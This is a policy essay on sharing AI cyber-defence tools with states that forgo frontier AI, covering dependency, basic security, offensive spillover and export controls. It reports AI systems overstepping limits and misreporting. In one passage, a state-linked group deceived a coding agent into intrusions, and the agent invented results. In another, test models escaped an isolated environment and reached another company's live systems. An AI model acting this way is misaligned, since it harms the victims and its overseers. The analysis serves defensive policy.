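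In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). They did not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

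This secrecy was selective. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. It seems reasonable to publish findings that threaten no current system and withhold those that might, and Goldwasser draws a similar line.

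States that lack the details can still do a good deal. The post-quantum standards are public, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect those standards, so any government can begin switching to them now. But it would have to replace the old methods itself in every system that uses them, without being able to judge how urgent the work is or which systems should come first. It also has to accept that the NSA, a foreign eavesdropping agency, knew of the weaknesses months before it did. Nothing public indicates that the NSA has exploited them, but a government whose messages the agency might want to read will consider the possibility.

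### The objection that everyone faces the same attackers

Critics of vetting point out that attackers also target countries without access. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported an open letter in August from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others. The signatories warned that organisations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water plants would face many attacks as AI made advanced hacking cheaper. A hospital in a state without access faces the same risk, and criminals may target it more often as Glasswing's partners become harder to break into.

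Supporters reply that early fixes protect the hospital too, if it uses the same software as the partners. They can add that wider access would make attackers more likely to get the model early, and that countries with weak defences would suffer most if that happened. This reply is strong for widely used software.

The case is weaker for a country's own software and for mistakes in how an organisation set up its network. In AISI's December test, a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start. A vendor's patch would not have fixed that, but a defender with a capable model might have noticed it.

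The head start is also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It thought these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. According to CSIS, most assessments put China slightly less than a year away from such models, if it does not have them already. Once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, withholding the original from a friendly government protects very little. The case for vetting is therefore strongest in the first months after a new capability appears. A supplier could give up little security by promising states that forgo frontier AI access after a fixed delay.

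A state could keep its promise to forgo frontier AI and still be careless with passwords, so the promise doesn't show that it could use the model safely. Under the rules that IAPS proposes and Anthropic applies, the state would have to improve its security before it got the strongest tools. A supplier that wanted to reward restraint might therefore have to pay for those improvements first.

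## The case for self-reliance and the case for basic security first

A state that meets all of a supplier's security requirements might still decline the offer, either because it wants to rely on itself or because it wants to get basic security right first. A government can hold both views, but they lead to different judgments of particular offers. If a supplier handed over a capable model permanently and without conditions, advocates of self-reliance would have little left to object to, but those who put basic security first would still be concerned about who would install the patches. If a foreign government instead lent a poor country fifty technicians for a year, those who put basic security first would be pleased, but advocates of self-reliance would worry about how the country would manage after the technicians left.

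### The argument from dependency

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that the networks that carry money, goods and information around the world tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state can use a hub against others if it has legal authority over the hub and its own institutions let it give the hub orders. It can collect information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect").

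American power therefore varies from one network to another. With its allies' agreement, the United States could monitor the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers and exclude countries from it. It could also obtain information from the companies at the centre of the internet, but in 2019 it lacked the domestic institutions to require them to cut off another country.

Frontier AI fits the theory closely. A few American companies run the leading hosted models, and the June 2026 directive showed that the US government could order one of them to cut off foreigners' access. A ministry that sends its code to such a model may also reveal where the code is weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that by July, American agencies including the NSA had been testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as cyber defence.

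Farrell and Newman argued against scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected global networks to have several hubs and their imbalances to shrink over time. There is some support for that expectation in AI. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot restrict them. A state with a second supplier is harder to coerce, but it may trust Beijing no more than Washington. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (2025) describes the spread of Chinese surveillance tools, which sixteen African governments had bought from Huawei, as a "leasing" of sovereignty.

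The timing of a supplier's withdrawal matters as well as its likelihood. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, warn that a foreign supplier can withdraw, throttle or reprice a capability, "often on the day the state needs it most". In the earlier illustration, a state facing losses of $1 billion a year saved $450 million by accepting shared defences with a 90% chance of continued supply. Now suppose that crises take up a fifth of the time but cause 60% of the losses. If supply never fails in calm periods but fails half the time in a crisis, the average chance of supply is still 90%, but the expected saving falls to $350 million. This is still well above the $100 million saved by a national programme. Dependency would therefore justify refusing a free offer only in combination with some other harm, such as the loss of specialists.

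### The satellite navigation precedent

The main precedent is satellite navigation. The American military owns GPS, though anyone can use it for free. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres, and it can still deny the signal in a particular area. European governments decided in 2002 to develop their own system, Galileo, despite American objections. China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellites in 2000 and completed a global system in 2020. Russia fits less exactly, because the Soviet Union built GLONASS as a military system during the Cold War and never relied on GPS. But most of GLONASS had stopped working by 2001, and Russia paid to rebuild it although GPS was free.

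The United States tried to reassure GPS users. It stopped degrading the signal in 2000 and announced in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would lack the ability to do so. When the private consortium that planned to build and run Galileo collapsed that same year, European governments could easily have dropped the project, but they paid for it with public money. They were partly motivated by wanting work for their space industry, but they also feared losing GPS, and years of reliable service from an ally evidently hadn't removed that fear.

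Owning a system doesn't make it reliable. Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, and many users barely noticed because their receivers also picked up GPS. Sharing ownership with allies also has risks. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost its place in the encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. It considered building a rival for several billion pounds, then dropped the idea in 2020.

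A state that forgoes frontier AI can't fully follow Europe's example, because it has promised not to build the equivalent system. It could still develop narrower tools, run open-weight models on its own computers, or pool resources with other states that have made the same promise. Owning a model would also be worth less than owning a navigation satellite, which works for ten years or more, because a model that is excellent at finding flaws today may be mediocre in a year.

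### Self-reliance in 2026

The June directive gave the argument from dependency a much larger audience. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) described it as confirming European fears of an American "kill switch". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quoted Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister: "It is never a good idea to have one option." In France and the Netherlands, politicians from the centrist Gabriel Attal to the far-right Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The EU had already launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative at the start of June to expand its data centres and chip production.

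Before NATO's July summit in Ankara, Stanciuc reported that European allies were demanding access to American models while building their own defence AI. These aims are consistent, since a government can use a foreign model while preparing to lose access to it. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies can have every capability their adversaries have if they move first.

The EU is a supplier to its poorer neighbours. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), in *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), calls digital dependencies a core instrument of coercion in the countries around the EU, and recommends closer cooperation with those that hope to join. A candidate country that accepted this cooperation would reduce its exposure to hostile suppliers by depending more on the EU.

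Chatham House prefers coordination among middle powers to alignment with a superpower, because alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Middle powers could share information about threats, support cross-border response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. Chatham House also sees only a weak link between building AI infrastructure and cyber defence, so a government that responded to the directive by planning data centres may not be much better defended.

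In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, published eleven days after the directive, Helberg (2026) argues that countries which reproduce existing computers, data and models at home will stay a generation behind. Helberg speaks for the supplier as US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, but national AI programmes are expensive. Drawing on research in Kenya, Jani (2026) adds in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that pursuing digital sovereignty can sometimes deepen dependence. For example, a national data centre that runs a Chinese model on American chips would depend on two foreign powers.

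But self-reliance need not mean making everything at home. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) treats sovereignty as a strategic capacity that rests on those three qualities. Interoperability is the most useful of them to a state that forgoes frontier AI, because a state whose systems work with several models can change supplier.

Advocates of self-reliance could therefore accept much of what a supplier might offer. They could readily take patches and flaw reports, since the recipient keeps them whatever happens later. They could also take a model whose weights the state holds, though it would become outdated. They could accept hosted access for essential functions only with a second supplier or a fallback that the state had tested. A treaty might also protect a copy of a defensive model on servers in a third country. Under a similar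 agreement, Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in Luxembourg, on premises protected much as international law protects an embassy.

They would have reason to reconsider if a supplier kept a service running throughout a serious dispute with the recipient. The June episode offers little such reassurance. Washington lifted the ban after several weeks, but American policy remained in flux, as the think tank CEPA noted. The history of GPS suggests that even a good record may not be enough. A rehearsal could be more persuasive, with the recipient disconnecting the foreign service for a week to see whether its hospitals and payment systems stay safe.

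### The argument for basic security first

Supporters of basic security first support their case by pointing to how attackers usually get in. The NCSC judged that good practice would have stopped nearly all of the autumn attacks. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) registered a record 10,185 incidents in 2025, most of them fraud, phishing and malicious redirects, according to its *Cyber Security in Estonia* (2026). A model that finds flaws in source code won't stop people from entering their passwords on a fake bank page.

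Incident counts overstate the case for basic security first, because a thousand phishing messages may do less harm than one intrusion into a power grid. But neglecting basic maintenance can also cause serious damage. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

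Poorer states often lack the institutions to do this work. The Inter-American Development Bank's *2025 Cybersecurity Report* (2026) found only nine countries in Latin America and the Caribbean equipped to protect critical infrastructure, although attacks were already disrupting tax administrations, ports and hospitals. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) discusses access to frontier AI and institutional capacity together. The two belong together because a ministry with no list of its own computers can't tell which of them a newly discovered flaw affects, however good the model that discovered it.

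Bargaining for a model could also distract a government from this work. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly argues that Washington's focus on keeping advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure.

The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO, 2026), an intergovernmental body, wants states to plan for resilience and sovereignty together. In its June policy review, it recommends that they designate critical systems in law, build spare infrastructure, diversify suppliers, arrange trusted hosting abroad and prepare for disruption. Foreign money could pay for much of this, but only the state can pass the laws.

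### Estonia's doctrine for smaller states

Raieste and colleagues give the most detailed version of the argument. Their ten-member group included people from government, banks, a university and Nortal, a technology company that sells to the public sector and so has a commercial interest in some of the recommendations. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs presents the result as a white paper. Estonia suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 and has faced a much larger adversary ever since. The group assumes that some attacks will succeed and wants to stop them from paralysing the country.

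A government begins by naming its Minimum Viable State, the few functions whose loss would, within minutes or hours, threaten, for example, life, public order or the payment system. These include emergency lines and population registers. Tax collection can run badly for a day, so it goes in a lower tier. For each top-tier function, the government chooses whether to run it in-house, regulate a domestic supplier, pool it with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially with rights to audit and leave. It also records what the function depends on and rehearses a fallback. Estonia needed a fallback in 2017, when a chip flaw forced it to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. The country kept working because people could prove who they were in other ways.

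The next task is to remove easy ways in, such as unpatched software, default credentials and networks without internal barriers. Raieste and colleagues argue that even patient, well-funded attackers start with these and save their better techniques for when they need them. They propose a short list of compulsory controls, independent audits, and a regulator that can take an unsafe service offline, as an aviation regulator can ground a fleet. The regulator would also cap the number of internet-facing entry points and privileged accounts at each regulated organisation, and lower the cap every year.

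They think the custom systems built around a frontier model are a more important strategic asset than the model itself. If they are right, a state that owns those systems can switch to another model if it loses one. They still want defensive AI to sort alerts, contain minor incidents without waiting for a person, and help modernise old government software, which they think it can do in months instead of years.

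Much of this would be hard for a poor country to copy. Estonia is small but rich and highly digital, and the doctrine relies on auditors, courts and a regulator with enough staff to confront powerful companies.

The paper also contains evidence against relying on routine upkeep alone. For widely exploited flaws, the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from around two months in 2018–19 to five days in 2023, and attackers now sometimes exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it. Few ministries can patch everything in five days without automation. Installing updates promptly can also expose an organization to attack. In the SolarWinds breach, which came to light in 2020, attackers hid malicious code in a software update that went to roughly 18,000 customers.

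Supporters of basic security would welcome an offer that included trained staff, replacements for old systems, and AI that maps a network or tests patches. They would see little value in sending thousands of flaw reports to a ministry with nobody to act on them. Their view would be weaker if a growing share of serious damage occurred on well-maintained networks. AISI's December test is only weak evidence of this, because the network was neither up to date nor monitored. A donor could test the view more convincingly by giving similar ministries equal sums, having some spend the money on AI tools and others on staff and upkeep, and then hiring testers to try to break into all of them.

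## Whether defensive tools can be shared without helping attackers

A supplier helping a state that forgoes frontier AI could send patches, provide access to a hosted model, or hand over the model itself. Each option would protect the recipient to some degree, but each could also help attackers. The size of this offensive spillover depends on how much the work of defending a program overlaps with that of breaking into it.

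### From discovery to patch

Defenders and attackers begin with the same two steps, finding a flaw in a program and confirming that it is real. To find a flaw, they read the code or feed the program odd inputs until something breaks, which is called fuzzing when it is automated. To confirm it, they usually build an input that reliably makes the program crash or misbehave.

Attackers and defenders do different work once they have confirmed a bug. An attacker turns the crash into an exploit by controlling the failure precisely enough to read data or run commands. A defender has to find the cause and write a fix that leaves the rest of the program working. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the defender's work for the Chrome browser. Checking and ranking a report used to take an expert from 5 minutes to more than half an hour. AI agents now do much of this and draft candidate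 fixes for most vulnerabilities. Google estimates that checking, fixing, testing and release take one or two days in total, after which the user still has to restart the browser.

Defenders sometimes build exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at producing exploits. A supplier could try to remove that skill from a tool before sharing it, but the recipient would then have more false alarms to sort through, which would be especially hard for a ministry with two security specialists.

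### Patches as information for attackers

Releasing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out where the flaw was, then attack any machine that has not installed the fix. Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can sometimes read a fix before users receive it. An ordinary fix typically takes weeks to reach the version most people run, although Google adds serious ones directly to the current release. In July 2026, Google was piloting two security releases a week to shorten the delay.

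AI has greatly increased the number of these leads. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major releases combined. The fixes make people who update promptly safer, but a country that updates slowly may be less safe for a time, even if nobody has given its attackers a tool.

Withholding patches for common software from a restraining state would serve little purpose, since the vendor publishes them for everyone. The supplier does have to decide whether to tell the state about flaws before patches are released. A report on an unfixed flaw contains much of what an attacker needs, and each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Microsoft has long given selected security companies details of flaws shortly before releasing the patches. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its confidentiality agreement, after details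 of a Windows flaw had leaked.

Finding flaws before software is released gives attackers the least help. Google's AI tools examine changes to Chrome's code every day, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Attackers could not exploit these flaws because nobody was running the affected versions. A supplier could offer the same checks to a state that is writing a new tax or hospital system, with very little benefit to attackers.

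### Three forms of sharing

A supplier can keep a tool and share only its defensive outputs, such as patches, flaw reports and attack signatures. The alternatives are to offer a hosted service or to hand over the weights of a deployable model.

| | Defensive outputs | Hosted service | Deployable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers could gain | The location of particular flaws, for use against machines that lack the fix | Whatever a dishonest user, or a thief with a stolen login, extracts before the supplier notices | The whole capability, permanently, with safeguards they can remove |
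| Whether the supplier can monitor or withdraw it | It can stop sending new outputs but cannot recall old ones | It can do both | It can do neither, though it can withhold newer versions |
| What the recipient must reveal | Almost nothing for common software; code or logs if the supplier searches the state's own systems | The code, logs and questions that it submits | Nothing |
| What it costs to run | The supplier pays for the search; the recipient pays staff to test and install fixes | A fee for each use, and staff to act on the results | Computers, electricity and specialists, and staff to act on the results |

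The fees for a hosted service can be hard to predict. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, once partners had used up their free credits, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A program of a million lines comes to roughly 10 million tokens, so reading it once would cost about $250. But an AI agent rereads code many times and writes at length about what it finds. Trent Brunson of the security firm Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 without realising it and get little of value. (Trail of Bits makes a competing open-source tool.)

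*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) raises the possibility of a closed model that still runs on the user's own machines, sealed so that nobody can inspect or alter it. The recipient would not have to send its code to the supplier, and the weights would remain secret. The supplier could decide who received the model but would see little of how they used it.

### What a supplier can see

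The best evidence on hosted services comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts it from the company's disclosures. A group that Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state built software around the company's commercial coding agent and used it against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people intervened at a few decision points. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its output.

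The group got the agent to cooperate by convincing it that the work was a test of defences. A request to probe a network for weaknesses reads much the same whether it comes from the owner or an intruder, so a supplier cannot rely on screening requests alone. It also has to know who is asking and whether the network is theirs. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has moved in this direction since October 2026, with three levels of access and fewer automatic blocks for those who qualify. A government could go further and register its networks with the supplier, so that the service would refuse to work on any others.

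Monitoring did expose the campaign, but only once the group had gone after about thirty targets. If the group had been running a downloaded model, no supplier would have been monitoring its use, and the victims would have had to notice the attacks themselves. Open weights also let people retrain a model, and *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) points out that they can do this to detect malicious activity or to produce harmful material.

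However, sharing a model helps attackers only to the extent that it is better than what they can already download. That gap is narrowing. In a British and American evaluation in July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated network intrusion in one of ten attempts. Sharing a model about as capable as Kimi K3 would add little danger, but it would also give the receiving state little that it couldn't download for itself.

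A recipient could also cause harm by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running them with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a failure by the people running the test to contain the models. If OpenAI could make that mistake, a ministry running a powerful model for the first time could too.

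### Finding, fixing and exploiting

The largest public test of whether AI can find and fix flaws by itself is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyse the August 2025 final. Seven teams' systems worked without human intervention for about 143 hours on 53 projects adapted from real open-source software. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models.

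In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a system earned up to two points for supplying an input that proved a vulnerability by making the program fail, and up to six for a correct patch, with fewer points for slower answers. It earned nothing for a working exploit. In an earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, the machines attacked each other's programs as well as defending their own. The newer contest's scoring shows that engineers can build a useful defensive system that proves vulnerabilities without exploiting them. Such a system can still help attackers, because they can use the proof too.

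DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43, or 68% of the 63. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12.

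The patches that do exist may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI patching tools and had reviewers examine every patch that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the rejected patches suppressed the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Among the finalists, accuracy ranged from 100% for a team that filtered its patches strictly to 23% for a team that submitted bursts of invalid patches.

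This gap between finding and fixing flaws is probably the strongest reason for caution about sharing a tool instead of its results. An attacker can stop once the tool has found and proved a flaw, but a defender gains nothing until it fixes the flaw. Recipients with good engineers can do that, while others would have a growing list of unfixed flaws to keep secret.

DARPA had the systems released as open-source software, so attackers can use them too. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had used theirs to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Attackers can adopt a new tool without going through procurement. The attack frameworks that Britain's NCSC warned about in November began as tools for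 testing defences, so defensive tools have already been turned to attack, although there is no public evidence that this has happened with DARPA's systems.

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, is a more encouraging case. Google Project Zero (2024) announced the agent's first real-world discovery, a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite. The developers fixed it the day they received the report. SecurityWeek noted that the flaw was in an unreleased version, so users were never at risk.

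In 2025 the agent found another SQLite flaw, which only attackers knew about then. Walker (2025) says in *A summer of security* that Google had intelligence that someone was about to exploit the flaw, and that the developers fixed it first. Walker is a Google executive, and the company has published few details. If the account is right, the discovery gave attackers nothing, because they already knew about the flaw. Searching for flaws therefore helps attackers least in popular software, which they have already searched heavily, and more in obscure programs that nobody had bothered to attack.

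The research group Epoch AI asked whether newer models are improving equally at finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, and Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one is explicitly about defence.

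The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

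If Epoch AI is right, a supplier could share a slightly older model that finds flaws nearly as well, while withholding the largest recent gains in exploiting them. The recipient would lose some accuracy, because Mythos Preview was better at telling serious flaws from trivial ones. This evidence dates from June and doesn't cover models released since.

### Arguments about the balance between attack and defence

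Some scholars expect AI to favour either attackers or defenders overall, which would make the details of sharing less important. In April 2025, Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments for each side from the literature and considered how AI might strengthen or weaken them.

The best arguments that AI favours defenders rest on their ownership of the networks they protect. Defenders design these networks, can watch everything that happens on them, and can use as much computing power as they can afford. An intruder has to run tools on the victim's machines or send data out for analysis, and risks discovery either way. Attackers may therefore have to use smaller models once they are inside. This advantage doesn't apply to searching open-source code for flaws, which attackers can do on their own computers. Defenders also share what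 they learn, so an attack on one can help the others protect themselves.

However, an attacker can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Defenders have to keep their systems running, so they are rightly nervous about hurried changes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Defenders also need approvals that attackers don't. Many defenders use the same code, so one flaw can expose them all.

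Lohn illustrates the attacker's advantage with a strong defensive AI that blocks a million possible ways in and a weak offensive one that finds only a thousand. The attacker can get in if even one of the thousand is not among the million. If the defender has closed 99.9% of the openings and the attacker finds a thousand at random, the chance that all thousand are closed is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore gets in about 63% of the time. If the defender closes 99.99%, the attacker's chance of getting in falls to about 10%.

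The calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. Lohn also considers the opposite case, in which the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, leaving the attacker with nothing. Giving a state the same model that its attackers use should bring it closer to this second case, if the state searches first and fixes what it finds. The overlap would be incomplete because a model finds different flaws on different runs, which is why Google scans Chrome's code repeatedly.

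Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. The arguments suggest that, among states that forgo frontier AI, the same tool will be more useful to a government that already knows and controls its own networks. Better AI might eventually let a small organisation configure its systems as well as a large company does, which would help poorer states most. But it wouldn't by itself remove the need for approvals or the fear of breaking something, which can slow a ministry as much as a lack of skill.

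### Biological tools

Health agencies can share most surveillance tools with little risk. An outbreak alert contains a place, a suspected disease and a number of cases, none of which helps anyone make a pathogen. Sequencing machines read genetic material but do not produce it. The genomes they yield carry more risk, because a skilled laboratory can recreate some viruses from a published sequence without a sample. Scientists recreate viruses this way for legitimate research, and they publish genomes because tests and vaccines depend on them.

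Models for designing biological material may help attackers more. Corsi and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has deep ability within a narrow range. They list both discovering treatments and designing harmful agents among the uses of such a system. This complicates the proposal in *Sharing the AI Windfall* to offer "defense-dominant" narrow models, since a model can be narrow without favouring defence. Because sharing can take three forms, a supplier worried about a design model could keep it and share its outputs, such as the design of a diagnostic test or a candidate vaccine.

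Another worry is that general-purpose chatbots might coach an untrained person through laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goals and safety training. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

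Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

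The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, though less so than the headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In some ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality by providing the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks.

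The study by Hong and colleagues cannot show what stronger models would do. Participants often struggled because the AI gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also did not test trained biologists, who already have the manual skill the novices lacked and might gain more from a design model.

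### How to measure the spillover

Counts of real attacks can't show how much each form of sharing helps attackers, because they vary too much from year to year to reveal the effect of one sharing programme. Google Threat Intelligence Group recorded 100 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

A controlled experiment could test how much sharing defensive tools helps attackers. Researchers would build copies of a typical ministry's network, some fully patched and others weeks behind. They would randomly assign attackers to groups with the same time and budget. One group would have only public tools. Each of the others would also get one form of help: new patches, early reports of software flaws, a monitored account on a model hosted by the supplier, or a model they could run themselves. The group using the hosted model would have to get past the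 supplier's checks, by deception if necessary, and would lose access if caught. In a second round, the defenders would receive the help instead.

Let s be the rise in the share of successful break-ins when attackers have a given form of help, d the fall when defenders have it, and q the chance that attackers would obtain it after the supplier shared it. For the recipient, sharing does more good than harm when:

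d > q·s

Sharing patches that are already public gives attackers nothing new. If dozens of governments hold a deployable model, the probability that it leaks to attackers could approach 1 within a few years. The supplier would also have to count the harm outside the recipient countries, because attackers could use a leaked model against any country.

Such an experiment is affordable if AI agents do the attacking. It would need about 200 attempts in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful break-ins from 10% to 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 in AISI's December test, so model fees would come to about $34,000 a group. Human attackers would cost far more, but the experiment should include some, because people can guide a model past the points where it gets stuck.

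The biological equivalent would repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues using current models and harmless stand-ins, with some trained biologists among the participants. If 5% of people finish without help, showing that AI raises the figure to 10% would take about 435 people in each group, nearly six times as many as in the original trial.

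## How export controls treat security tools that cross borders

A supplier that has decided a tool is safe to share may still need its government's permission to send it abroad. Governments use export controls to license sales of weapons and "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with military uses. Most of these rules for security tools come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group founded in 1996 that now has 42 member states, including the United States and Russia but not China.

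Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of items to control. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to allow. For example, a European Union regulation (2014) updated the EU's common list to match decisions made in Wassenaar and similar bodies. Global Affairs Canada has published a guide that incorporates Wassenaar's list of December 2023. Two members can therefore apply the same words differently, and a company with engineers in both countries has to comply with each country's rules.

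### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software" to their export control list. Researchers had found European spyware on the devices of activists in Bahrain and elsewhere, and governments wanted a say in who could buy it.

To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that it runs external instructions. Spyware fits, but so do many exploits, because an exploit often has to get past the operating system's protections before it can run an attacker's commands.

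However, the members did not control intrusion software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes Made to the Lists 2012-2016* explains that every instance of it is different, and that anyone who took an infected computer abroad might have broken the law. The members instead controlled what people use to make and run it:

- systems and equipment for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software (entry 4.A.5)
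- software for the same purposes (4.D.4)
- "technology", which in export law means know-how, for developing intrusion software (4.E.1.c)

The definition of "intrusion software" excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools, which researchers use to study how programs work. The controls also exempt anything already publicly available, as *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) pointed out.

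Security researchers objected most to the control on technology. Someone who finds a flaw in a browser may need to explain to its developers how an exploit gets past the browser's protections. That explanation is arguably know-how for developing intrusion software, and sending it to developers in another country is an export. Public information is exempt, so the researcher could publish the exploit without a licence but might need one to report it privately to the developers.

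The control on software affected penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their networks and report weaknesses. The testers' tools generate and deliver exploits, much as a spyware company's products do.

Some of the alarm came from critics who wrongly thought that every exploit needed a licence. Access Now, a digital rights group, observed in 2015 that people understood the controls poorly, partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the list of controlled items. The complaint about know-how, however, was sound.

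### The American draft of 2015

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published a draft rule on 20 May 2015. The rule would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and a letter from exporters explaining what each product could do (BIS, 2015). BIS also proposed to refuse licences by default for tools that contained or supported zero-day exploits.

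Companies and researchers sent in well over 200 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, partly because its security engineers work in many countries. American law also treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreigner inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so a company could need a licence for a conversation between two colleagues in California. BIS never put the draft into force, and in 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the entry.

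Japan had already applied the entry by then. In September 2015 HP's Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to the developers, withdrew from running a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo. Winners at such contests hand over their exploits on the spot, and HP cited the difficulty of obtaining export licences that quickly.

### The 2017 exemptions and the American licence exception

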